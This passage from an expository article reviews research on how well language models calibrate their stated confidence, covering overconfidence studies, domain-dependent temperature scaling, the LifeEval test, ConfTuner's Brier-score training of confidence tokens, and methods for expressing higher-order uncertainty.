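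Asking about the options one at a time easily produces such contradictions, and a developer could rescale the four numbers to add up to 100%. Inconsistent confidence across logically related questions is harder to fix. For example, telling a model who directed a film can't make it harder to work out where the director was born, so the model's confidence shouldn't fall. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, estimated a Qwen model's confidence on two-step questions like this from the agreement among 16 sampled answers. On 31% of the questions, confidence was lower when the model was given the answer to the first step. The model's stated confidence fell on only 4.9% of questions, but mainly because it was near 100% on almost all of them.

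Language models can be extremely overconfident on difficult tests. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, a 2026 audit, tested language models on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question. The main models answered only 16% to 29% of questions correctly, and their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy.

Models are also overconfident when asked for intervals. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) asked several models to estimate unfamiliar quantities and give 99% intervals, which contained the true value only 65% of the time. If the errors were normal and centred on zero, the true σ would be about 2.8 times the σ implied by the intervals. Conformal prediction raised coverage to 99% on these questions, but a correction fitted to one kind of question may not suit another.

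### Why one correction doesn't fit every task

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on six sets of questions in a preregistered study. Average confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles and on judging whether a supplied answer was false. But all except the smallest were underconfident on science questions and reading comprehension, where they did well. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact figures may not apply to newer ones.

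These sets differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues also built LifeEval, a test that varies difficulty directly. The model receives a person's sex and current age and guesses their age at death. It then states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, and the researchers calculate the real probability from US life tables.

The next table shows the averages for the hardest and easiest versions. The last two columns give the standard deviation of a normal distribution that would produce each probability, treating ages at death as whole years.

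| Guess within | Stated confidence | Actual probability | σ implied by confidence | σ implied by actual probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% | 3 years | 12 years |
| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% | 16 years | 12 years |

A single σ of about 12 years fits the actual probabilities, but no single σ fits the stated ones, because they put too much probability both close to the guess and far from it. Multiplying σ by a single factor can't correct both errors, since σ has to be almost four times larger for the 1-year question and about a quarter smaller for the 20-year one. Multiplying every confidence by 79/88, the overall ratio of accuracy to confidence, also fails, because it reduces the 34.2% only to 31% and moves the 80.5% further from the truth, to 72%.

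LifeEval on its own is weaker evidence against a single temperature. If we treat each average as one yes-or-no forecast, a temperature of 0.5 would change 34.2% to 21% and 80.5% to 94%, both in the right direction. But no single temperature works across the other question sets, because the logic puzzles need one above 1 and the science questions need one below 1.

A meta-distribution over one shared temperature wouldn't solve this either, because it would average the corrections for hard and easy tasks, much as a single interval averaged summer and winter errors. A temperature that varies by domain, like those fitted to different hospitals, matches these results better.

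Such a correction needs a measure of difficulty that is available before the answer is marked. In LifeEval, this measure is the radius stated in the question. Sorting questions afterwards by whether the model got them right does not help, because Matta and colleagues point out that even a calibrated model is overconfident on the questions it got wrong.

On LifeEval, the five models marketed as reasoning models needed much less correction than the six chat models. Their calibration error averaged 3.7 percentage points, compared with 15.0 for the chat models, and their confidence followed the actual probability more closely, with a correlation of 0.94 compared with 0.48. At the other extreme, Claude Haiku 3's confidence hardly changed with difficulty, so when the best achievable probability fell by 10 points, its overconfidence rose by about 10 points.

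### Training the confidence tokens

When a language model is about to state its confidence as a percentage, it assigns a probability to each number from 0 to 100. These probabilities seem to form a meta-distribution, meaning a distribution over confidence levels. A model might put all its probability on "70", or half on "50" and half on "90". Both distributions have a mean of 70%, but the wider one could indicate that the model is less sure of that figure.

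Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, train these probabilities directly. Let qᵢ be the probability of the token that expresses confidence cᵢ, and let y be 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The loss is a version of the Brier score:

loss = Σ qᵢ (y − cᵢ)²

If the answer has a true probability p of being right, we can average over y and separate the result into three parts:

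average loss = p(1 − p) + (m − p)² + V

Here m is the mean of the confidence distribution and V is its variance. Training can't change p(1 − p), but it can reduce the loss by moving m closer to p or making V smaller. With p = 0.7, putting all the weight on "70" gives an average loss of 0.21, while splitting it between "50" and "90" gives 0.25. Li and colleagues prove that the loss is lowest when all the weight is on the token closest to p.

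Like the average-error losses that Bengs and colleagues studied, this loss trains the model to remove the spread, whether or not the model has good evidence for its confidence. Any spread left after training may show only that training was incomplete. Penalising (y − m)² instead would leave the spread undetermined, as happens with one label per X-ray.

The spread of an ordinary model's confidence tokens is also hard to interpret. In LifeEval, 91% of the chat models' stated confidences were multiples of 5%, although only about a fifth of whole percentages are. Some of the spread may therefore reflect a tendency to use round numbers.

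ConfTuner makes a model's stated confidence better calibrated. Li and colleagues trained three models on HotpotQA, a set of questions that need several reasoning steps, and tested them on that set and four others. Average calibration error fell from 28 to 11 percentage points for a Llama model, from 38 to 29 for a Qwen model and from 44 to 19 for a Ministral model. The improvement varied between tasks. The Llama model's error fell from 48 to 4 points on HotpotQA but only from 14.7 to 13.9 on StrategyQA, whose questions don't spell out the reasoning steps they need.

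### When the spread describes the readers

Models also express confidence in words such as "probably", which people interpret differently. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) represents this variation with a Beta distribution, the two-outcome case of the Dirichlet. Several other language models, standing in for human readers, judge how likely a statement sounds. The mean of the Beta distribution is their typical judgment, and its concentration, α + β, measures how closely they agree.

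The method then corrects the wording in three steps:

1. Adjust the mean with a curve fitted to past right and wrong answers, and keep the concentration the same.
2. Search a list of hedging phrases for those whose Beta distributions are closest to the adjusted one.
3. Have a language model rewrite the answer using those phrases.

Yeh and colleagues report that this reduces calibration error by up to 58% on the kinds of question used to fit it.

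The concentration doesn't measure doubt about calibration. If every reader takes "almost certainly" to mean about 95%, the distribution is narrow, even if statements containing the phrase are right only 60% of the time. Yeh and colleagues don't adjust the concentration because it has no "natural target" in the data. Even with the concentration fixed at 20, moving the mean from 90% to 60% increases the standard deviation from 7 to 11 percentage points, although no one has learned anything new about how far to trust the figure.

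The method can also build the Beta distribution from repeated answers instead of readers' judgements. It sets α to the number of answers in the largest group with the same meaning, and β to the number of other answers. The standard deviation is 12 percentage points if 8 of 10 answers agree, and 4 if 80 of 100 agree. A user could make the spread as small as they liked by sampling more answers, but this would only measure the model's rate of agreement more precisely. It wouldn't show whether answers with 80% agreement are right 80% of the time.

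### Asking for the doubt itself

A more direct approach is to ask the model for a range of probabilities. *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities* (Yang, Muandet and colleagues, 2026) develops prompts for this, because they find that methods based on a single probability can fail, for example on ambiguous questions. *XU-RS* (2026) describes two versions. In one, the model reports a lower and an upper probability for each answer, and in the other, the researcher builds the interval from several reported predictions.

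Variation between a model's repeated reports doesn't necessarily reflect doubt about its calibration. Matta and colleagues note that sampled answers vary because the program chooses tokens at random, so treating the variation as uncertainty about the world requires an extra assumption. Consistency can also be misleading. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), a study of how models interpret probability words, found that a model's consistency with itself was only loosely related to its agreement with human readers.

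A range is a useful warning only if calibration error tends to be larger where the range is wider. Direct evidence of this for language models is hard to find. The two overconfidence studies and the main ConfTuner results don't provide it because they evaluate only one confidence figure per answer. The closest result is Johnson and colleagues' experiment with the digits of π, which tested second-order calibration in a small language model trained on pairs. But the experiment used the probabilities of whole statements, and the model did not report its own uncertainty.

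Michael and colleagues suggest that future research ask models to estimate their total score on a test and state how certain they are of that estimate. Suppose a model states 70% confidence on each of 100 independent questions. If it treats that 70% as perfectly calibrated, its 80% interval for the number of right answers should be about 64 to 76. If it treats the true rate as uncertain, with a standard deviation of 10 points around 70%, the interval should be about 56 to 84. The extra width reflects the model's uncertainty about its own calibration. A researcher can check the intervals by giving the model many tests on different subjects. About 80% of the scores should fall inside the intervals, and the gap between confidence and accuracy should usually be larger on subjects where the intervals are wider.

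Repeated labels could provide another test. Ahdritz and colleagues need several independent labels for each input, but a factual question has only one right answer. If the model samples its answers at random, though, it may be right on one run and wrong on the next, so whether each run is correct could serve as the label. Before the runs, the model would give a distribution over its chance of answering the question correctly. Pairs of runs on each question would then show whether that chance varies between questions as much as the stated distributions imply.
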